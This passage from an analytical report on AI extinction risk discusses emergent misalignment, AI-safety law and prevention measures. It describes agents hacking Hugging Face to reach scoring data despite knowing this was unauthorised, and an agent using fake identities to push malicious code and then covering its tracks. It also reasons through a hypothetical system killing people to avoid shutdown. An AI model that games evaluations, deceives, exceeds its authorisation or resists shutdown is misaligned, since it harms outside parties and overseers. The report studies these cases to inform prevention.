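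The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone doesn't explain it. The model seems to have learned from the assistant's apparent bad faith in the original examples. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's earlier behaviour.

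Some questions bring out much more misalignment than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before it was trained on a narrow task helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also changed this activity in similar ways for the training examples and unrelated questions. None of the learning schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well while leaving the model much better aligned in general.

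These results make accidental hostility somewhat more plausible. It had seemed unclear what in training could favour hatred. One answer may be that models already contain a range of characters from human writing, and careless training can bring out the hostile ones. But a model that says AI should enslave humans may only be imitating a fictional villain. To show that it had hatred as a final goal, researchers would have to find that it harmed people even when this didn't serve its other goals.

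### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a collection of 898 cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, on a message board they were not supposed to have.

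OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had AI tools classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at its busiest time. An agent could have several reasons:

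| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

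About 60 per cent of the agents were mainly trying to understand or gain access to the scoring program, and about 30 per cent were mainly trying to find solutions or records. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the second aim and describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. This difference matters little for the question of intent, because in both accounts the agents were trying to pass and sought information from Hugging Face to help them do so.

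By the test for intention, the agents intended to break in, because they would have had no reason to if they already had the information. The harm to Hugging Face was a side effect, since losing control of some private data and having to repair its systems didn't improve any agent's score. The break-in didn't improve their scores either. Many agents already had an answer that OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

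The agents also often recognised that nobody had authorised what they were doing. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

Still, the agents were not completely indifferent. Some refused to take part. One proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). A third kept using stolen credentials but refrained from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines. Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely had much effect on what the agents did. The agents dropped the email, which might not have worked, but most of them continued the attack. This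 looks like the slight regard for people in Christiano's argument, which saves them only if the system has to give up very little to spare them.

The intrusion involved hundreds of agents, but they worked together, unlike the firms in case C, which compete and have no common plan. The agents divided up the work and followed coordinators, and some ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments that would help the others. One company was running all of them.

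OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. It publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were behind the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and later wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

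The figures on motive are rough. The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications of motive in detail. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free computing credits worth roughly $400,000.

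The tests also ran without many of the protections that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most for extinction risk.

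### Pressure on a software maintainer

The second incident came to light on 28 July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had been testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges, with internet access and without some of the usual safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

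In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI says the agent did all this to solve the challenge, and that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". In the terms used for the reference cases, however, the deception was a means, because the plan depended on the maintainer believing the false identities, just as the plan in case A depends on the staff being unable to reach the off switch. If the code had been added to the software, the damage to other people who installed it would have been a side effect.

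AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If it thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, it meant to deceive the character but did not knowingly deceive a person. An error in the instructions also led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. That can't fully explain their behaviour, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

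Several organisations contributed to this incident. Anthropic and OpenAI made the models, while AISI chose to allow internet access and switch off the filters. AISI accepted responsibility for its part, acknowledging that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved and had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened. It also said it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, because that instruction had not previously seemed necessary.

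### Where the taxonomies would put the incidents

Both incidents would count as malfunctions under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and as accidents under the simpler split between accidents and misuse. Google DeepMind's scheme would class the Hugging Face intrusion as misalignment, since many of the agents knew that OpenAI had not authorised it. The AISI incident could be misalignment or a mistake, depending on whether the agent knew that the maintainer was real.

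Neither incident did harm on the scale that Critch and Russell's taxonomy covers, but the taxonomy's questions are still useful. OpenAI is a unified group, so a larger version of the Hugging Face intrusion would be classified by what OpenAI expected. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. It is hard to say what "the creators" expected, because the team that saw the warning and the leaders with the power to act on it were in different parts of the company.

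The AISI incident is hard to classify because the questions are about a technology's creators, and AISI did not create the models. Its decisions nevertheless gave them the opportunity to do harm. A classification based only on what Anthropic expected would leave out AISI, the organisation that has said the most about its own mistakes.

### Are machines already outbidding people?

If something like case C were under way, machine demand should be raising the price of things people need. The clearest measurement is for electricity in the United States. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. Its independent market monitor recalculated the 2025–26 auction without data centres and found that they accounted for about $9.3 billion of the total of about $14.7 billion. That is roughly $140 for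 each of the more than 65 million people in PJM's area, although businesses pay part of it.

This is good evidence that data centres can make electricity more expensive for everyone else, but weak evidence for case C. Many data centres do work that has nothing to do with AI, and they belong to companies that sell mostly to people or to firms that serve people. High electricity prices also encourage companies to build more power plants, whereas the supply of farmland can't grow much.

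The evidence is weaker still for land and food. Data centres occupy far too little land to noticeably affect the world's food supply, and local disputes over their water use don't show that people are losing access to drinking water. A more worrying sign would be farmland rents rising across whole regions beyond what any crop could earn, with automated firms as the tenants.

### Expert estimates by route

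Few surveys ask experts *how* AI would cause a catastrophe. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett did so in a survey published in 2021, to which 75 of 135 researchers in AI safety and governance responded. The respondents assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause:

- One superintelligent system with the wrong goals takes control.
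- Many AI systems seek influence, and people eventually lose control of them.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society.
- AI causes a war or makes one worse.
- People misuse AI on purpose.

Cases A and B fit the first scenario best, and case C has most in common with the third. The survey's respondents disagreed widely, with no clear favourite among the scenarios, and many thought the cause could well be something outside the list. The survey predates ChatGPT and all the evidence above, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It also asked about existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, so the answers don't estimate how likely extinction is by each route.

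A larger survey by AI Impacts in 2023 asked separately about only one route, loss of human control. Researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A different group gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. If the wording of a question can reverse the order, small differences between estimates for different routes probably mean very little.

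In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gives a personal forecast of a 35 per cent chance of human extinction from loss of control and a further 50 per cent from industrial dehumanization. He assigns 28 of the 35 percentage points to extinction becoming inevitable before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. For industrial dehumanization, the more gradual route, he places 40 of the 50 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s.

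The gradual route can kill everyone only if the first route doesn't, and Critch thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that it won't. His 50 per cent figure for the gradual route therefore implies that, if humanity survives the first route, the gradual one has about a 77 per cent chance of killing everyone (50 divided by 65).

That is hard to expect from a process that people could watch for years and that most people with power would want to stop. It depends heavily on the minority that Critch expects to accept extinction. Even a reader who agreed that a slow, many-sided process was at least as dangerous as an early loss of control gave lower probabilities than Critch did.

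Critch partly accepts the objection that AI able to run an economy would probably kill everyone sooner in some other way. He thinks loss of control is the more likely cause if everyone is dead by 2035, and that the gradual route accounts for most of the risk of extinction after that. His forecast is therefore consistent, but the 50 per cent figure depends on people keeping control of extremely capable systems for years and then failing to use it to save themselves.

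Critch's 50 per cent estimate also covers more than case C. He expects the gradual route to kill people through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. Deaths in armed conflict would usually be deliberate, and he doesn't say how much of the 50 per cent he attributes to war.

Critch bases his forecast of when very capable AI will arrive on years of research and more than a decade of private forecasting practice, which he says he can't convey in a blog post. Readers therefore have no record to check it against. The forecast is useful mainly as a precise statement of what he believes. It also shows that someone who takes loss of control very seriously can still consider the market route more dangerous.

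## What does each classification imply for prevention?

Critch and Russell propose remedies for each of their six types. Critch and Tsimerman believe many solutions exist but deliberately propose none, because any means of preventing an omnicide gives somebody the power to prevent it, and they chose not to discuss who should have that power in their article.

### Removing the reason to kill

In case A, the system kills because people might switch it off. In the earlier numbers, finishing the programme is worth 100 to the system, killing everyone who could interfere leaves it with 90, and a shutdown leaves it with 0. One remedy is to make the system as willing to be switched off as to finish the programme.

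Suppose its designers compensate it whenever people switch it off. If the compensation is less than 90, the system still prefers to kill. If it is more than 100, the system prefers a shutdown to finishing, and might do something alarming to provoke one. The system works normally and accepts a shutdown only when the compensation is between 90 and 100. The width of this range equals what the system loses by killing, so the designers have less room for error as killing becomes easier.

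Compensation could also be part of a deal. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying misaligned systems that are still too weak to take over. An AI company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. In return, the system would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security holes it knew about. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side.

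The offer suits a system with less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. More capable systems will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals, so it has little to lose by helping people. A system that could take control outright would have much less reason to accept, especially if it always wanted more resources. The deal might therefore come too early to influence the system in case A, but an earlier system could warn people before they built that one.

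Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a similar argument about systems that could try to seize power but can't be sure of succeeding. Such a system might cooperate if it had the option.

The main difficulty is getting the AI system to trust the offer. It can't sue a company that breaks its promise, and it may suspect that the offer is a test, since developers sometimes train models on invented facts. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends giving priority to deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, over deals that depend on long-term promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls credible commitments "dual-use", because methods that make promises believable also make threats believable, and so could help an AI system to extort people.

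### Would legal rights make peace more attractive?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a more permanent arrangement. At present, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and the first system will have a reason to resist. They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other side does:

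| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Threats of punishment add little if the system already expects to be switched off. A promise not to switch it off isn't credible either, because people would gain by breaking it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. People and AI systems could then trade, and an attack would end the trading. If each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, each will have more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades, which is more than it would get by winning a war.

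This result depends on how much each side cares about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades required. But discounting can also cap the total value of trade. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than a successful attack. For trade to be worth more than an attack, the discount has to be below 0.06 per cent per trade. A system that expects its owner to replace it next year may discount the future much more steeply.

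Even without discounting, a side that expects an attack does best to attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and hope that legal rights would help convince each side that the other's intentions are peaceful. They also cite evidence from human conflicts, including an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but all of it is about people, and AI systems may respond to trade differently.

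People also need something to sell. They could sell land and other resources only once, so in the long run the argument depends on their labour. If computer chips are scarce, an AI system might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. If energy is scarce, people use up energy the system needs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let people starve. Rights could therefore remove the motive in case A without removing the one in case B.

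They expect trade to become more valuable as AI becomes more capable, under the right conditions, because the system's own time is then worth more. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion from a model of bargaining over resources. A more capable system gives up more output when it leaves people a given share of resources, so it has to value their welfare more to do so. Suppose a plot of land gives people a benefit of 10. A system that could produce 20 from the plot has to value each unit of their benefit twice as much as a unit of its own output to leave them the land. If it could produce 200, it has to value each unit of their benefit 20 times as much.

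If all this fails, people can still try to detect the plan. A system that means to kill people has to take them into account, so its reasoning or messages may reveal the plan. The agents that broke into Hugging Face often wrote that nobody had authorised the attack, and a monitor that read those messages as they appeared might have stopped it. But in case B the system may never think about people, and in case C a firm's records would show only ordinary purchases.

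### Limits on impact

A system that accepts shutdown would also be safer in case B, as long as someone notices what it is doing to the farmland and switches it off before the harvests fail. Deals are less useful, because the system is not hostile to anyone. If it respected property rights, it would have to buy the farmland rather than take it, and case B would become a version of case C with a single buyer.

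Because the absence of hostility doesn't protect anyone in case B, the system must either value human survival or have limits on what it can do. Limits are Critch and Russell's technical remedy for impacts that are bigger than expected. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure impact. A simple version changes the system's objective to:

U − λD

- U is what the system gains by pursuing its goal.
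- D is how different the world would be from what it would have been if the system had done nothing.
- λ is the size of the penalty for each unit of difference.

In case B, building on farmland was worth 90 and building in the desert was worth 50. The system will choose the desert if the penalty for farmland is more than 40 higher than the penalty for the desert. This works even if the system doesn't care about people. A large enough penalty would also deter the system in case A, since killing everyone changes the world a great deal.

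D is hard to define. If it measures how much land changes use, a hectare of wheat counts the same as a hectare of sand, so the system has no reason to use desert instead of farmland. The designers would have to add food to the measure, and then everything else that matters to people. But if they could list all of that, they could have put it in the system's goal.

Critch and Russell also consider barring AI systems from significantly affecting some features of society. A chatbot that gives personal advice, for example, could avoid any action that it expected to have a significant effect on unemployment. If the system can't predict its own effects, a trusted outside source could measure them and report them to the system, which would learn from experience to respect a boundary it didn't understand. That might work for unemployment but not for extinction, because the system would have to cause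 an extinction before it could learn to avoid one. In 2023, Critch and Russell described all these methods as preliminary and said researchers had barely tried them in real settings.

Limits on individual systems can also fail when many copies of a system are running. If software persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person has a pleasant time, but if a million copies each persuade someone, the park is unbearably crowded. Critch and Russell therefore want AI systems to be sensitive to scale. Each copy would need a rough estimate of how many others there are and would have to act more cautiously when there are more.

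This is harder in case C. Suppose 10,000 firms each buy 0.01 per cent of the world's farmland. A rule that stopped any system from affecting more than 0.1 per cent of farmland would allow every purchase, and together the firms would own all of it. To prevent this, they would have to share their plans, which competitors are reluctant to do.

### Systems that are unsure what people want

Many developers want their systems to have a large impact, for instance by curing diseases, so they can't simply minimise impact. Critch and Russell discuss assistance games for well-intentioned projects that turn out worse than expected. In these games, the system's objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and has to learn about them from the person's behaviour.

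Uncertainty about what people want gives the system a reason to let them stop it. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that people would gain 100 from solar panels on farmland and a 40 per cent chance that they would lose 100. If it builds without asking, the expected gain is 60 − 40 = 20. If it asks first and people stop it whenever they would lose, the expected gain is 60. Disabling the off switch would be a mistake by its own standards, and so would deceiving people, because it needs accurate information about their preferences.

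If the system is certain, it has no reason to ask. Suppose the designers forgot to include food among the things people might care about, and the system is sure that people would gain 100 from the panels. Asking can't improve on that, and if people would wrongly stop the project 5 per cent of the time, asking reduces the expected gain to 95, so the system expects to do better by ignoring them. Critch and Russell warn that assistance games can malfunction in this way when their parameters are wrong.

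The technology could also change what people want. If a system persuaded people that humanity should make way for machines, it could then satisfy their new preferences by helping to replace them. Some people might welcome such a change in their values, but others would be horrified at the prospect.

A related problem arises if the system cares about something measurable that only roughly tracks human welfare. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* finds that such a system is less aligned than it appears in the ways a bargain requires. For example, a system that cared only about how many people were alive might feed them but take everything else.

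Finally, people want different things. Critch and Russell think a realistic game needs at least four players: the system, its creator, its user and the rest of society. Once there are also multiple AI systems, each may undo what the others have done. They say the field will need a theory of how multiple systems can serve multiple people at once, but they don't offer one.

### Careless companies, criminals and states

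Safety methods don't help if developers choose not to use them. To prevent harm from willful indifference, Critch and Russell want industry standards, outside audits and continual checks on how products affect people, like those for food and drug companies. They also want AI systems whose decisions people can understand, because otherwise an auditor may find no fault with a harmful product. They cite research suggesting that a system could become much easier to understand with little loss of performance. It is unclear whether this applies to today's largest models, but if it does, companies have less excuse for building systems that auditors can't understand.

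An audit could reveal the dangers of the systems in cases A and B before anyone released them. It would be less useful against owners who know that their system could kill everyone and don't mind, unless the auditor could stop them.

For criminal weaponization, Critch and Russell suggest making software harder to modify. Suppose a company releases a program that describes pictures, with a filter that rejects any picture containing people. A criminal could remove the filter and use the program to track someone. Program obfuscation scrambles the code so that it still works but nobody can easily separate the filter from the rest. The most promising method, indistinguishability obfuscation, was too inefficient for practical use when they wrote. Obfuscation also offers no protection from a system that is dangerous without modification, or from a state that can build its own.

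For state weaponization, Critch and Russell suggest using AI to help countries reach agreements and share control of powerful systems. They propose starting with a video game in which one person knows the goal and another has the controller. An AI mediator would suggest messages for them to exchange, and in later versions it could propose contracts. One problem is that both sides may like a deal only because they have different beliefs. For example, two people who bet against each other both expect to win, and at least one is wrong. Critch and Russell call AI peacemaking a long shot but think the potential benefit makes it worth exploring.

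### When every owner gets what they asked for

In case C, better obedience changes little because the software already obeys. Critch and Russell think diffuse risks require rules that apply to all the firms, along with institutions that can see their combined effects.

One proposal is to regulate algorithms much as governments regulate food and drugs, which requires some way to classify and test them. A standard notation could help, similar to the diagrams that engineers use to document software, including where people are involved. Companies could also report their use of computing and communications, as they already do for money and controlled substances. One or more institutions would monitor the worldwide activity of algorithms, called the "algorithmic economy", and check whether people could still redirect it or shut it down. If only some countries adopted such rules, harmful software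 might move elsewhere.

This would address the cause of case C better than inspecting each firm would, but the institutions would have to monitor more than computing. They would also need land registers, rents and harvest figures, because a complete list of the world's chips and AI models doesn't show how much land is left for food. And they would need the power to stop a purchase that is harmless on its own.

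Kulveit and colleagues look at the gradual loss of human influence more broadly. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), they propose estimating how far disempowerment has gone, preventing AI from gaining too much influence and strengthening human influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists three of their research priorities:

- Distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.
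- Find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened.
- Measure how well different interventions work.

The second priority seems especially important for case C, because each step in the process may be so small that nobody notices it until people have already lost their authority. A law to protect farmland would be much easier to pass while voters still have some power over their governments.

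*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also argues that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. In case C, this might mean controlling the land. If the law reserved enough farmland for food, what the firms' software did with the rest would matter less.

Other proposals would give people a share of the income from AI. *Position* (2026) recommends a "token tax" on AI use, measured in tokens, the small units of text that language models process. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, as oil-funded states may do. It overstates this comparison by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Its advice to act early is sensible, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal the tax or keep the money.

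### Industries that serve only people

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch argues for keeping people powerful in a different way, by building up the human economy, meaning the industries that serve people but not machines. A hospital company has a commercial reason to keep its patients alive, so it might also lobby against pollution that machines could tolerate. Critch wants humanity to achieve "regulatory capture" as a special interest group, the way some industries gain influence over the agencies that regulate them.

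He also supports laws that require human involvement in industry and social movements that celebrate humanity. But he thinks business is neglected and potentially more powerful. As evidence, he says OpenAI's release of a chatbot anyone could use did far more to make policymakers aware of advanced AI than all the earlier reports and arguments.

Critch works on health care and co-founded a company in the field, so he has a financial interest in the idea. His other reasons are that medicine is a good test of whether AI can look after people while respecting their choices, and that rival countries would find medical AI less threatening than some other uses of AI. If China made great advances in AI for education or entertainment, for example, the United States might worry about propaganda.

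One reader asked how these industries could keep their influence over regulators if people had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't. He said that people must, almost by definition, keep some power over machines to survive, and that he wants to preserve the power they have now. For example, patients still influence the health care industry because they are its final customers.

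That answer is coherent, but it means the proposal works only if people start early and stay rich enough to have influence. If wages collapse, patients without other income can't pay for treatment, and hospitals lose money and influence too. Another reader objected that machines can expand so quickly that anything specific to humans will soon be tiny by comparison. Critch plans for human industries to gain enough from AI over about five years to keep pace. He doesn't show that they can, and he himself forecasts that humanity probably won't survive.

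Health care also does little about the immediate problem in case C, which is that people can't afford food. Stronger farms would be more useful, particularly if they owned their land and could refuse to sell it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) makes a related proposal for "human-only" service zones, but combines it with progressive taxes on what AI agents earn. The taxes would pay for basic infrastructure for everyone, so people would depend less on wages.

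### How far do the classes guide action?

The table compares the main measures by their likely effect on each reference case.

| Measure | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that accept shutdown | Removes the motive | Helps if people notice in time | Little effect, since owners want to keep their software running |
| Deals with AI, or legal rights for it | May remove the motive | Little effect | Rights could make it worse |
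| Monitoring of a system's reasoning | Could reveal the plan | Helps only if the system considers people | Finds ordinary business decisions |
| Limits on each system's impact | Deters killing if the penalty is high enough | Helps if the measure includes food | Each purchase may be within the limit |
| Reserving farmland for food | No effect | Helps only if the system obeys the law | Addresses the cause |
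| Industries that serve only people | No effect | Little effect | Helps while people have money |
| Slower AI development | Gives more time | Gives more time | Gives more time if automation slows too |

Knowing whether an AI system needs people dead helps in choosing some measures, such as deals and monitoring. But several measures work against both deliberate harm and indifference, and few of them do much when responsibility is diffuse. The number of independent decision-makers may therefore be a better guide to prevention than whether a system intends to kill.

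Critch and Russell's types are harder to use in advance because they depend on what the developers expect. In case A, the remedy is an impact limit if the laboratory underestimated how much its system would change the world, an assistance game if it expected large benefits and no serious danger, and an audit if it knew of the danger. A laboratory that has underestimated its system doesn't know it, so it would need all three protections from the start. The classification couldn't show which one was missing until something had gone wrong.

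Slowing AI development is the clearest example of a measure that could help in all three cases, but its effect depends on what is restricted. In his essay, Critch favours reducing the risk of losing control of AI through regulation that allows a wide range of uses but strictly forbids AI research with no human involvement, in which systems could rapidly improve themselves. This could delay the systems in cases A and B, but it would do less about case C if existing AI could already automate mines, factories and power plants.

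Readers of the essay disagreed about a pause. One thought even a single year would substantially improve humanity's chances. Another expected limits on large training runs to push researchers towards methods that need less computing power, which would let smaller groups build dangerous systems. A third worried that progress would jump when the limits ended. Both objections apply mainly to limits on computing, and less to a pause that also slows the use of AI in industry.

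The conflict between cases is more direct for other measures. *The Agent Economy* recommends emergency kill switches for critical infrastructure. In case C, these could let people stop automated firms before food ran out. But in case A, the system kills people because they could switch it off. Adding more switches, each with its own staff, would give it reason to kill more people unless it also accepted being switched off.

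Legal rights for AI create the opposite conflict because they could help in case A but make case C worse. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide, the robots that crowd people out have legal rights equal to people's. Salib and Goldstein would grant AI fewer rights. They oppose rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction, take no firm position on voting, and suggest that AI systems could lose their legal protections if they used their wealth to become better at harming people.

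*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a similar worry about "A-corps", legal entities through which AI systems could hold assets. The worry is that a system might behave well until it was rich enough to turn on people. The paper argues that a misaligned system would try to acquire resources even without an A-corp, and that courts could monitor and confiscate assets in an A-corp more easily than hidden ones.

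These safeguards are designed for a system that breaks the rules or prepares to attack, but case C requires neither. An AI system with property rights could buy farmland at the market price, honour every contract and still contribute to starvation. The law could bar AI systems from owning farmland but let them own other property. This would keep many of the benefits of trade, and it would protect people's food as long as the systems needed peace more than the land.

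## Which routes do laws and company safety policies cover?

The laws that deal most directly with AI catastrophes are the European Union's AI Act and three American state laws, from California, New York and Illinois. All four regulate companies that develop the most advanced models. They clearly cover a system that kills people to stay switched on, as in case A. Whether they cover case B depends on details such as how the system acquires the land, and case C is mostly outside their scope.

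### California's "catastrophic risk"

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". In the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It also has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

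- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Case A fits easily. Killing the staff would be murder if a human did it, and the system does it to evade their control.

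Applying the murder clause doesn't require deciding whether a machine can be guilty, because the test is what the law would call the same conduct in a human. Intent still matters, since whether a killing is murder depends on the killer's state of mind. Anyone who applies the clause therefore has to imagine a human who did what the system did, with the same knowledge and goals.

Case B is less certain. The law doesn't define "incident", so it is unclear whether a famine that lasts several years counts as one, though the famine in case B has a single cause. It is also unclear which of the three things the system has done. If people try to stop the construction and the system prevents them, it has evaded their control. If it tricks farmers into signing over their land, it would have committed theft by false pretense, which the law specifically mentions. The deaths would then count even if the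 system had never thought about food, because they only have to arise from an incident that involves theft. But if the system buys the land honestly and nobody tries to stop it until the harvests fail, probably only the murder clause could apply, and that depends on what the system knew.

Case C fails nearly every part of the definition. A famine that builds up through thousands of purchases is hardly a single incident. Buying land at the market price isn't a crime, and each owner still controls their own software. The phrase "materially contribute" would suit case C quite well, since a developer doesn't have to be the only or main cause of the harm. But the contribution counts only if the incident and the model's behaviour also qualify.

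An earlier draft was somewhat broader. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a version with a threshold of 100 people, in which the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability. A lawyer could perhaps have argued that one company's model buying land for thousands of firms was a course of conduct, but this would have been harder to argue if the firms had used a dozen different models.

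The $1 billion threshold doesn't cover case C either. It requires damage to property or loss of property, and people in case C mainly lose the ability to afford food.

Even in case A, the law mostly requires developers to be open about the risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments it makes of the risks from using its models internally, which matters because the laboratory in case A may never have released its system. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The agent in AISI's incident deceived an outside maintainer, so this clause would not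 have applied to it.

According to an early analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the bill set no particular standards for the plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

### What New York changed

The original bill for New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used a different test. It covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm could come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human did it.

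The final text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops that wording and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the two definitions identical. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, then reached a compromise with its sponsor. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

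The change matters most for case B. Recklessly causing a death is manslaughter in New York, so the original bill would have covered a system that detected a risk of famine and went ahead anyway. The final list names murder, assault, extortion and theft, but not manslaughter.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. New York treats a reckless killing as murder if it shows "depraved indifference to human life", which sounds much like case B. But courts reserve that charge for extreme cases, and nobody knows how they would apply it to a machine that has no attitude to human life. A lawyer could also argue assault, which in New York includes recklessly injuring someone.

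The final version adds a clause for a model that evades control. Under the original, a system that blocked its off switch and caused a disaster would have counted only if a weapon or a crime was involved. The original didn't require a single incident, so deaths could have added up over time, but it still would not have covered case C, where the firms commit no crime.

The final version also dropped the original's strongest duty, which barred companies from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large.

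### Audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws, so the result for each of the three cases is the same as under those laws.

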